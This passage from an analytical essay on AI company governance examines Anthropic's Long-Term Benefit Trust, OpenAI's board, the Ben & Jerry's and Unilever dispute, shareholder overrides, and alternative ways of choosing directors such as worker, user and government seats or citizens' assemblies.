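Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Christiano, a former trustee, thinks this process could end in a permanent loss of human control. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The founders run the company, so the plan would almost certainly have been the same without the Trust. But the Trust's directors could have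 refused to sign the filing, or insisted that Anthropic promise to slow down alone in some circumstances.

Anthropic's mission-appointed directors may deserve some credit for a new fund. The company said in October that it would put 5% of its shares into the fund, which may support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported that month. The fund is separate from the Trust. Directors normally have to approve new shares, so they probably voted for the fund, but that would not show whose idea it was. The founders have pledged to give away most of their own stock, so they may not have needed persuading.

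The Trust's empty seat is easier to judge because only the trustees could fill it, and the failure to do so was entirely theirs. By early October, five months after Jay Kreps resigned, they had still not replaced him, so their directors lacked a majority while the company was preparing the offering.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations. The trustees reportedly advised the company to limit the release. If they did, this is their most important publicly known advice, because it concerned a specific model and the company followed it.

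It is much less certain that the advice changed the decision. Anthropic's managers had strong reasons to restrict a model that could help criminals attack banks or hospitals, and they would probably have done so anyway. The Trust may have prevented serious harm if managers were planning a general release before they spoke to the trustees. If managers had already chosen a limited release, the trustees simply agreed with them. Agreement can still be useful, since a chief executive who expects complaints from investors or customers can point to independent support. But agreement does not show that the trustees could have stopped a release that managers wanted.

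### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to let the department use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, even though the government threatened to treat the company as a risk to military supply chains. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

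In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog), UCLA legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt uses this dispute to test how much corporate structure matters. He notes that OpenAI had the industry's most elaborate mission protections and "did not visibly resist", while Anthropic had weaker protections but a leader willing to risk the whole business. He concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" explains the difference.

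The timing supports him, because the Trust's directors did not become a majority of Anthropic's board until April, two months after the dispute. They could not have forced Dario Amodei either to refuse the department's demands or to give in. If the Trust had not existed, Amodei would probably have made the same decision.

But Anthropic's structure may have made it easier for Amodei to act on his convictions. A chief executive who puts the business at risk would normally worry that investors would replace the board, but outside investors had only one seat at Anthropic. A mission body isn't the only source of such protection, since Mark Zuckerberg's votes would equally protect him if he refused a government's demands. OpenAI's investors could not replace its board either, so this protection isn't enough to make leaders resist a government. This fits Goldblatt's view that structure can allow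 leaders to resist but cannot make them willing to do so.

The comparison between the two companies is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI made its agreement after Anthropic had faced the consequences of refusing, so its choice was different. OpenAI may also have argued for limits in private, which is presumably why Goldblatt wrote "visibly". And a comparison of only two companies can't separate the effect of their leaders from the effects of their other differences.

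Over a longer period, conviction and structure are connected because boards choose chief executives, though Goldblatt also treats them as separate explanations. OpenAI's directors tried to replace their chief executive in 2023 and failed. The Trust may help choose Amodei's successor, and that choice could matter more than any vote its directors take while Amodei is in charge.

Goldblatt argues more broadly that OpenAI uses the public benefit corporation backwards. Legislators designed it for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, so it protects directors who sacrifice some profit. Because OpenAI started with a public purpose and added profit later, the same law now protects its directors if they sacrifice some of that purpose. Delaware also lets companies exempt their directors from damages for careless decisions. Goldblatt thinks this exemption covers the decisions that a company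 with a mission most needs to police.

That criticism is convincing for ordinary business decisions but weaker for safety decisions, where OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the mission. The agreement with California applies this rule to every decision members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role. If the committee took up a military contract because of how the department might use a model, its members could arguably consider only the mission. It is unclear whether the committee has authority over such a contract, so the directors' willingness to claim that authority could matter as much as the rule itself.

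Goldblatt names three dangers that even stricter rules would miss: steady commercial pressure that never leads to a formal decision, demands from a government, and executives who act without consulting anyone. The Hugging Face incident suggests a fourth danger, a serious failure during routine work that nobody thought important enough to bring to the board, and a right to approve releases doesn't help with that.

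### Why private influence looks like inaction

Critics of both companies have relied on the absence of public evidence. Weissman did so in criticizing OpenAI, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* similarly argues that Anthropic has never publicly demonstrated that the Trust could do something stockholders disliked. That absence is a fair objection to a company that asks for trust, but it is weaker as evidence that directors do nothing.

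Directors with real influence rarely need to use their formal powers. Managers may change a plan before the committee sees it because they expect the committee to reject it, or they may simply run another test when the committee asks for one. In both cases outsiders see only the model's release date, which is also all they would see if the committee never asked a question. Directors also have to keep business secrets, and companies usually announce decisions in their own name, so news reports tend to credit the company, as in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

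An outsider can learn little about whether a committee is active from the absence of public disagreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee is equally likely to be active or passive, and that an active committee has a 10% chance each year of a disagreement becoming public, while a passive one has no chance. After one year without a public disagreement, the probability that the committee is active falls only from 50% to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). After five such years, it is still 37%.

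Good news is hardly better evidence of an active committee if managers had their own reasons for it. Suppose a company would pause training after a serious incident 90% of the time with an active committee and 80% of the time with a passive one. If you initially thought there was a 50% chance that the committee was active, seeing a pause should raise your estimate to only 53%.

The most useful evidence would therefore be of a decision that managers would not have made alone. It could come from a director who resigns and explains why, or from a recorded vote against the chief executive. A dated record of a single release would also help if it included the release date managers first proposed, what the directors asked for and what changed before the model came out. Kolter's testimony supplied part of such a record, but only because OpenAI was being sued.

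## Can directors who answer to no one harm their own mission?

Most critics of mission-appointed directors worry that they will do too little, but Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that such directors can also do too much. Fried and Reiter think directors who are free to ignore investors may cost those investors a great deal of money and still leave the mission worse off than if the directors had done nothing.

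Fried and Reiter call people like the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees "guardians". They argue that a company installs guardians because it believes that it should benefit society as well as its owners, that directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to make it do so, and that a few independent people can act for society instead. Guardians can do this only if they can override investors and investors cannot easily replace them.

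That arrangement removes the usual controls on directors. Investors can dismiss ordinary directors and pay them in shares so that they gain when the company does well. Fried and Reiter say no company can pay guardians for benefiting humanity, because the goal is too open-ended. The standard worry is that guardians may therefore give in to founders, staff and investors, but little stops them from starting a fight they can't win. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm or endanger investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They call the danger of this happening "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company where they think it first happened.

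The claim about incentives is slightly too strong. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving an AI company's staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, or funding it with bonds it need not repay if it meets social goals. But according to the chapter, safety is hard to measure, and shares paid out after three years won't make anyone worry about a danger decades away. The chapter also cites research finding that companies set social and environmental targets so low that executives nearly always meet them. Companies could offer such incentives, but there is little reason to expect them to keep guardians committed to the mission.

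### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the company to support social causes. Its share price halved between 1993 and 1999, which attracted buyers. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) reports that in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever offered $43.60 a share, while a group led by Cohen offered $38. The directors of Ben & Jerry's also demanded an independent board to look after the social mission, and Unilever accepted this condition.

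That board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two. The other nine went to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of the nine. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. The agreement did not specify how to settle disputes that involved both the board's responsibilities and Unilever's, such as where to sell ice cream.

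The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not. Fried and Reiter treat these years as a period without open conflict. The board may also have been successful in those years, but the two sides settled in private, so nobody can count how often it got its way.

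The dispute that ended this concerned Avi Zinger, who had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. A special committee of the board began examining the human rights implications in 2019, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they are, so Fried and Reiter conclude that Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel.

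On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence, which was due to expire at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that this was not its position and accused Unilever of breaking the 2000 agreement.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked, including rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The board then sued Unilever, and a federal judge refused to intervene while the case was pending. The board and Unilever settled that December, but the board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking its statements about Gaza.

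Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum limited the independent directors to nine years, counting past service, which forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left two directors, both company appointees, though Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair. As of May 2026, the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

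### Which losses came from the decision?

Fried and Reiter point out that Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars during this fight, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. It is much less clear how much of that fall the directors caused.

| Loss to Unilever | Size | Link to the 2021 decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuits and investigations in Israel and the US | Full cost not public | Strong |
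| Promises in the settlement with the board | $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups; at least $20 million for Palestinian almonds or almond farmers over ten years | Strong |
| US states selling Unilever shares and bonds | Almost $1 billion | Strong, but Unilever did not lose this sum |
| Fall in market value in July 2021 | Almost $10 billion | Unclear |
| Fall in market value over the following months | $20–26 billion | Weak |
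| Retirement of the chief executive, Alan Jope | | Weak |
| Spin-off of the ice cream brands | | Partial |

The clearest reaction was the states' sale of Unilever shares. More than 30 states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total at almost $1 billion. But when a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them, so the sale takes no money from Unilever's business. The sales could still have lowered the share price, though $1 billion was less than 1% of Unilever's market value at the time, about $150 billion.

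Fried and Reiter, who give the figure of $10 billion for the fall, acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. One news report they cite attributed the drop to rising commodity prices. Fried and Reiter do not compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies on the days of the announcement and the results, as a careful study would. The larger figure Gioino reports covers a longer period, when even more was going on. In January 2022 a prominent fund manager called Unilever's obsession with social issues "ludicrous", but a news report on Jope's retirement blamed the "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK.

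Unilever also had an ordinary reason to sell its ice cream business, since its profit margin there was less than half that on products such as personal care. Fried and Reiter say only that the wish to escape the directors "may well" have played a part. The only losses that can be traced to the decision with confidence are about $25 million in promised payments, some of which would buy almonds Unilever could use, plus legal bills and a lot of bad publicity. These losses are very small for Unilever.

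### Did the directors get the opposite of what they wanted?

The directors wanted Ben & Jerry's out of Israel, or at least out of the settlements, but they helped to make its sales there permanent, which is the second half of "double trouble". Zinger went from holding a licence that could expire to owning the business.

But if the board had done nothing, Zinger would presumably have renewed his licence and gone on selling in the settlements. The board's real loss was the chance to end those sales later. It also made some gains, since Zinger did not get the rights to the English name and Unilever promised money for Palestinian farmers. The result was probably worse for the directors' cause than doing nothing, but not a complete reversal. Fried and Reiter suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding, in which case they may not have seen the outcome as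 a failure.

The two sides also disagree about whether the decision served the company's mission. Fried and Reiter say the historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and was described in its text as "nonpartisan". But they also quote a pledge in that text to "eliminate injustices" in international communities, which could easily cover the sale of ice cream in disputed territory. The mission was vague enough to support either reading, and "benefits all of humanity" is even vaguer. OpenAI's directors could take up a political cause that few people would now connect with AI safety, and sincerely believe that the mission required it.

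The trouble at Ben & Jerry's came mostly from a mismatch in the board's powers. The board could announce that the licence would end, but it could not stop Unilever from giving the business to the licensee. Van den Hoek concludes that a veto matters only if its holders can enforce it. OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake in 2023, when they had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman but not to keep his staff. Both boards went too far with one power because they overestimated what they could do with the others.

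### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk have avoided this

Self-appointed people have controlled large companies for decades without a crisis of this kind. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school, holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and its trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company.

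Fried and Reiter's explanation is that these bodies want much the same things as investors. The Hershey trustees must keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach that duty by appointing directors who put other aims ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four objectives. One is to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, which the foundation does largely by keeping control. The other three all need money from the company: supporting medical research, diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The Hershey trustees have no reason to stop the company from selling chocolate, though they may still have preferences that other shareholders don't share.

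These cases suggest that the danger to investors comes from giving guardians a mission that may require the company to give up profit, not from letting them choose their own successors. But Hershey and Novo Nordisk are poor models for AI companies because their guardians have rarely had to choose between the mission and profit.

OpenAI is more like Hershey than Fried and Reiter's contrast implies. The Foundation gains when the company's value rises, and its directors decide which causes get the proceeds. Fried and Reiter mention this as a reason the directors may hesitate to sacrifice profit. Anthropic's trustees have no such reason, because the Trust's share pays no dividends. Yet Fried and Reiter conclude that Anthropic's trustees are more aligned with investors, since the Trust's purposes include shareholders' interests and the Foundation's do not. They are right about the legal duties,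 but the financial incentives align OpenAI's directors more closely with investors.

### The case that they do too little

*Amoral Drift* is named after an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting more. Each shareholder has so few votes that none feels responsible for the result, so even those who would prefer a clean company sell their shares. Directors who want to avoid a takeover therefore drop the company's principles before a bidder can. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely ruled out such takeovers, but *Amoral Drift* predicts that pressure from staff and suppliers who hold shares will have the same effect.

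The chapter also gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic's trustees will resist such pressure. It cites research finding that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors identify strongly with their role as owners. Trustees who serve one-year terms and often leave are unlikely to identify with the role in this way, according to the chapter. It adds that shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company but presumably would not sue trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable.

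Other critics think the trustees have too little power, as the title *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggests. Fried and Reiter, who approve of limits on the trustees, found another limit in the certificate of incorporation in force before Anthropic's share offering. Some decisions could require consent from either the director elected by preferred shareholders or 61% of the board. The Trust's four directors out of seven, or 57%, would not have been enough on their own. An unpublished agreement listed these decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether they were trivial or included nearly everything important.

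Fried and Reiter give another reason to expect little from guardians. If guardians at one or two companies turn down a profitable but harmful project, rivals without guardians will take it up. This argument is convincing for a product that anyone could build, but less so for a company's own accidents. Better monitoring at OpenAI might have limited the attack on Hugging Face, whatever Google or xAI was doing.

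Fried and Reiter argue that the board went too far in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, while *Amoral Drift* argues that it was too weak to make the dismissal last. The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Which one is right depends on whether the board could have kept Altman in check without dismissing him.

### Would an override make guardians wiser?

Fried and Reiter recommend an override like the one in Anthropic's original terms, and call it a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that guardians would back off if investors strongly objected, because "they don't want to be thrown out". Fried and Reiter do not expect investors to use the override when humanity is really in danger. They argue that investors would not want a catastrophe either, and would fear public criticism or government action. The threat of an override would therefore mainly restrain unreasonable guardians.

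Critics of the Trust expect the same threat to make it useless. A simple calculation shows why both views could be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, winning a dispute is worth 10 points to the mission and keeping the trustees in place for later disputes is worth 30. If the trustees fight and shareholders use the override, the mission loses both. If p is the chance that shareholders use the override, the trustees should fight when 10 × (1 − p) is greater than 30 × p, which is when p is below 25%, and give way when p is higher.

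This sum is the same whether the trustees are right or wrong about the dispute. An override improves their decisions only if shareholders are more likely to use it against a bad decision than a good one. That seems plausible if trustees adopt a political cause with little connection to AI. It is much less plausible if they want to delay a model for six months because of a small chance that it could help someone cause a disaster. Shareholders would bear most of the cost of the delay but only a tiny part of the harm from the disaster, so they could oppose the delay even if they believed the trustees' estimate of the risk. The override is therefore likely to restrain trustees most in the disputes Anthropic says it created the Trust to handle.

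It also matters who can use the override. In early 2026 each of Anthropic's seven founders appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the company, or just under 14% together. If the override required 85% of the shares, as reported, the founders would have needed only a little more than 1% from other holders to block it, so they could have chosen which trustees to protect. If Mowshowitz is right about the newer terms, the override would be most useful in a dispute with the trustees to managers and staff, the same groups that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

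A shareholder override at Ben & Jerry's would have left the directors with no independent power to protect the mission, because Unilever was the only shareholder and could have used the override whenever it objected to a board decision. Requiring a large majority for an override leaves directors some freedom only when many shareholders must agree to reach that majority.

There is still a good argument for a formal override. Fried and Reiter call the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI "fully insulated" because investors had no legal way to remove them. Yet OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced out most of the board within five days, and Unilever bypassed Ben & Jerry's directors in less than a year. Powerful people will look for a way to get rid of guardians whether or not the rules provide one. With a formal override, guardians at least know in advance whom they have to persuade and how many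 votes they need. If OpenAI's directors had known that Microsoft and other investors could vote to reverse Altman's dismissal, they would have had a strong reason to prepare their case first. A better design might let shareholders use the override only after several months and a published reply from the guardians, so that the threat would discourage rash decisions more than well-supported ones.

### What can three companies prove?

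Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians could override investors for the sake of a mission that sharply conflicts with profit. They left out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no outside investors, and also Hershey and Novo Nordisk. These exclusions make sense for their question but leave very little evidence about whether an override works, since only Anthropic had one.

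Anthropic could easily have avoided a crisis so far even if its override has done nothing. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI's 2019 structure lasted about five. That is two crises in a combined 26 years, or roughly 8% a year. At that rate, a company would have a 79% chance of getting through its first three years without a crisis. Anthropic also differs from the other two in its founders, its age and the powers of its guardians. Fried and Reiter acknowledge they don't know why it has avoided a crisis, but say they are confident the override makes one much less likely. Fried was more cautious with Gioino, saying that others might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

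Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to add an override. They may be right about what founders who need investors' money will do. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who lived through the crisis at OpenAI, did not install guardians at the companies they later founded. But their choice is not evidence about what is good for the public.

Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, but he does not say which one or who hired him. That is a reason to check his account, and readers can check much of it against the court filings he cites. But many of those filings are Unilever's, and he calls Mittal the "anti-Israel Board chair". Van den Hoek relies more on the board's own complaint. She writes that the board decided unanimously after an investigation, and that Unilever at first said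 it had "always recognized" the board's right to make such decisions. Neither account is neutral, but they agree on the main events.

Van den Hoek, then a law student, also judged the structure more favourably. She called the independent directors' control of their own seats "surprisingly resilient" because, after two decades under an owner that did not share their outlook, they still held it and could still take that owner to court. She expected this control to survive the spin-off, but within months of her article, Magnum had changed the rules and the independent directors were gone. She may still be proved right if the court reverses those changes.

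## How else could directors be chosen?

The people who protect the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own successors, but they could share that choice with people other than investors. A company can create constituency seats, each filled by a defined group such as workers, users or a government. It can also choose directors by lot, or leave the board as it is and let an outside body decide certain questions.

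Most of this would not need a new law. For example, the OpenAI Foundation could promise to give a seat on the company's board to someone the staff elected. Anthropic's trustees could promise the same for one of their seats, unless the unpublished agreements they work under forbid it. Those who made such a promise might keep it only as long as they liked the results, so to last, it would have to be written into the organisations' legal documents.

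### Election by workers

German workers have elected company directors since the early 1950s. Large German companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, pays and dismisses the executives and has a say in large investments. In a company with 501 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. In larger companies they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents shareholders, can break a tie. Workers vote by secret ballot, and most or all of the directors they elect must be employees. Those directors have the same powers as the others.

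The effect of worker directors is hard to measure because companies that have them tend to be larger than companies that don't. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) avoids this problem by studying a reform of August 1994. Until then, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, however small they were. The reform ended this requirement for new corporations with 500 employees or fewer, but older ones had to keep their worker directors. Two similar companies could therefore have different boards simply because one had registered a few months later.

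The researchers compared corporations founded in a two-year window around the reform. They also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check whether something else had caused the differences. There was no sign that owners had delayed registration to avoid worker directors, which could have skewed the comparison. The table shows how companies with worker directors differed from those without.

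| Outcome | Companies with worker directors |
| --- | --- |
| Wages, allowing for differences between workers | 0.4–2.3% higher, too little to distinguish from no effect |
| Value added per worker | 2–8% higher |
| Buildings, machines and other fixed capital | Larger |
| Workers' share of the company's income | About 3 percentage points lower, not statistically significant |
| Profitability | No clear difference |
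| Revenue and employment | No sign of a reduction |

Some economists had warned that worker directors would reduce investment. They expected workers to demand higher pay once a company had bought expensive equipment, and owners to foresee this and buy less. If anything, the German companies invested more, which is reassuring for AI companies because they spend so much on computing. But fewer than one in ten companies in the sample had more than 500 employees, and none of the results concern a company whose product might be dangerous.

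The workers' own gains were also very small. The main estimates rule out a wage increase of more than 4%, although workers had a third of the seats and an interest in higher pay. This may be because German workers already had unions and works councils to negotiate with managers, or because a third of the votes is not enough. An older study by Svejnar, which Jäger and colleagues cite, found that wages rose by 6% in coal, steel and mining after workers gained half of the seats in 1951. If a minority of directors could barely change their own voters' pay, it would be optimistic to expect a minority at an AI company to change its whole direction.

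Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so a director they elected might care about the share price as much as an investor would. Some of the OpenAI staff who helped to bring Sam Altman back in 2023 had been about to sell their shares. Giving each employee one vote, however many shares they held, would stop the richest from dominating, but voters with shares would still gain from a higher price. A company could also let contractors vote, such as the people who label training data. Or it could restrict the vote to safety staff, but managers could then change the electorate by hiring and firing.

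The better argument for putting an employee on the board is that they can hear about a worrying safety test result directly from colleagues, without waiting for managers to report it. When OpenAI staff advised in June 2026 that a test linked to suspicious activity could continue, an elected director might have heard from a colleague who disagreed. Such a director would need protection from dismissal as an employee, since an engineer who could lose their job for asking awkward questions would probably ask fewer of them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the reasons for it, will have made employees more aware of that risk.

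Two bills in the US Senate would require large companies to let workers elect some of their directors, a third under the Reward Work Act and 40% under the Accountable Capitalism Act. Neither has become law, so an AI company would have to do this voluntarily.

### Seats for users

Community health centres in the United States treat patients whether or not they can pay, and federal rules require at least 51% of each centre's board members to be patients. HRSA's *Chapter 20*, a manual from the agency that oversees the centres, requires boards to have between nine and 25 members. The patient members must have used the centre in the past two years and, as a group, must reflect its patients in race, ethnicity and sex. The centre's employees and their close relatives cannot be members. Members who are not patients must bring skills in fields such as finance, law or local government, and no more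 than half of them may earn over 10% of their income from health care.

The rules do not require patients to elect anyone, and no outside organisation may choose a majority of the board. Health centre boards choose their own members, much as the OpenAI Foundation's board does, but the government limits whom they can pick. This would be the easiest kind of reform for an AI company to copy, because the present directors would keep the power to appoint. A cap on directors who earn money from AI, modelled on the 10% rule, would be even simpler.

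But boards can meet the 51% patient quota without finding typical patients, since even an accountant who visits once for a flu jab counts. Wright (2013), in *Who governs federally qualified health centers?*, used four years of federal data to sort board members into non-patients, patients who resembled the centre's typical patient, and patients who did not. Typical patients were a minority of board members. Interviews with 30 members confirmed large social and economic gaps between the patients on the boards and the mostly poor patients the centres served.

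Typical patients who did get a seat had less influence than their colleagues. Wright's *Do patients have a voice?* found that they were significantly less likely to chair the board or sit on its executive committee, which helps set the agenda. Patients seem to have made a difference when they sat on that committee. Wright's *Consumer governance and the provision of enabling services* (2012) studied services that help people reach a doctor and that insurers usually do not pay for. Centres with more typical patients on the executive committee offered a wider range of these services, but centres with a higher share of patients on the board did not. Neither group of centres provided a larger amount of the services. Wright and Ricketts's *When patients govern* likewise found that patients' share of the board did not predict how much free care a centre gave, and that the number of uninsured patients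 explained it much better.

These studies cannot show that patient majorities are useless. Nearly every centre had one, so the researchers mostly compared boards with a small patient majority to boards with a large one. A centre run entirely by doctors and bankers might have offered far fewer services, but there were no such centres to compare. Patients on the board may also affect things the data did not include, such as how staff treat people at the front desk.

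Board seats were supposed to ensure patients' involvement, but an account published by the Milbank Memorial Fund (2020) concludes that "in practice it has not been so simple." It describes one group of centres as relying on other ways to get patients' views, namely holding regular focus groups and hiring staff who share patients' experiences.

An AI company would find it much harder than a health centre to decide who counts as a user. A health centre serves one area, and its patients live with the results of its decisions. Users of ChatGPT or Claude live all over the world, and many of the people whom AI affects most may never use either. For example, a call-centre worker might lose her job to a model that her employer uses but she does not. Users also have an interest in cheap, capable and permissive models, so their director might favour sales over safety more often than not.

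If a company created a user seat, the health centre evidence suggests that the director should also serve on the committee that makes the important decisions, which at OpenAI would be the Safety and Security Committee. A director who understood how teenagers or nurses use a chatbot might notice a gap in its tests while serving on that committee, but could easily spend the year on business matters such as revenue if they served only on the full board.

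### Directors appointed by a government

The United States has put government appointees on the board of a private technology company before. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) to run the American part of a global satellite system. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) describes Comsat as a compromise, because Congress would neither give satellites to the telephone companies alone nor let the government own them. Lee Loevinger, then a Justice Department official, recalls in an interview on Comsat History that he suggested letting the president appoint some of the directors. He believed the suggestion probably did as much as anything to break a deadlock in the Senate.

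Comsat's board had 15 seats. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-3*, the president filled three of them for three-year terms, with the Senate's consent. According to a White House (1975) press release, telecommunications companies that owned shares elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected six. Congress had also worried about AT&T, the largest of those companies, and the 1962 act, reproduced in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, stopped any one telecommunications company from voting for more than three candidates.

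The president's directors could ask questions and report back, but the other 12 could outvote them four to one. There is little evidence of what the president's directors changed. A president who can choose anyone in the country may also still choose the kind of person a company would have picked for itself. In 1962, President Kennedy chose 13 men to set up the company, including several lawyers, a banker, a newspaper publisher and a union leader. The 1975 press release announced that President Ford was reappointing Frederic Donner, a former chief executive of General Motors.

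A government can go further when it controls more of the seats, as a more recent case shows. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies that guarantee over $7 trillion of American mortgages. During the 2008 financial crisis, their regulator took control of both and acquired all the powers of their shareholders and directors, as Fannie Mae's *Board of Directors* explains. In March 2025, a week after the Senate confirmed Bill Pulte as head of that regulator, he named himself chair of both companies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA director named chair of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2025). A coalition letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) says he dismissed 14 of their 25 directors and undermined the independent oversight that boards are meant to provide. In a letter to Pulte, the Office of Senator Reed complained that many of the new directors,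 one of whom resigned after a day, seemed to owe their seats to personal, political or business connections.

Both letters come from Pulte's critics, and the regulator had emergency powers that a president would not get from three seats out of 15. But the case shows the risk of any rule that lets one official remove directors at will. Comsat's directors had fixed terms and needed the Senate's approval, so a president could not replace them all in a week.

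For an AI company, the government is also a customer with its own plans for the product. If the US president had appointed directors at Anthropic, they would have had a vote on how to respond to the president's own Department of Defense in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. They might have argued for the public's interest in national defence, which elected leaders are entitled to define. But they would have done a poor job of protecting Americans who feared surveillance, or a mission that covers people outside the United States.

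Several governments could each appoint a director, which would spread power and represent far more of humanity. But directors see a company's security weaknesses and unreleased research, and the United States would be very unlikely to let an appointee of the Chinese government read about them. A group of allied governments might agree to share seats, but this would leave out most of the world's people. Some excluded countries would have good reason to see the company as an arm of a rival alliance.

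### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' assembly works a little like a jury. Organisers invite people at random and choose a group whose mix of ages, sexes and regions matches the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several meetings and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year.

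OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked a cross-section of the public for advice, though neither has used a full assembly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. A survey company recruited participants to match the country's adults in age, sex, income and region. They voted on one another's suggestions and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

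A simple majority vote could have let a large group impose its views on a smaller one. The researchers therefore used voting patterns to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, which gave them two groups, and scored each statement like this:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement scores about 0.72 if 85% of each group supports it. It scores 0.59 if 99% of group A but only 60% of group B supports it, even though most people in both groups are in favor. The final list included the statements that scored at least 0.723. The researchers then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own. The first model showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and religion, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness.

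So ordinary people can write usable rules for a chatbot without making it worse. But the researchers made many of the decisions that shaped the result. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates and anything they judged unclear, offensive or irrelevant. They set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues disclose these choices, and most look sensible, but a company that disliked the public's views could use similar ones to skew the result.

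For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to sensitive prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and reported about 80% agreement. A third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI used one of its own models to apply the Model Spec to each set of answers, so a different model might have produced a different figure.

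Participants disagreed with the Model Spec most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules, which developers and users cannot override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

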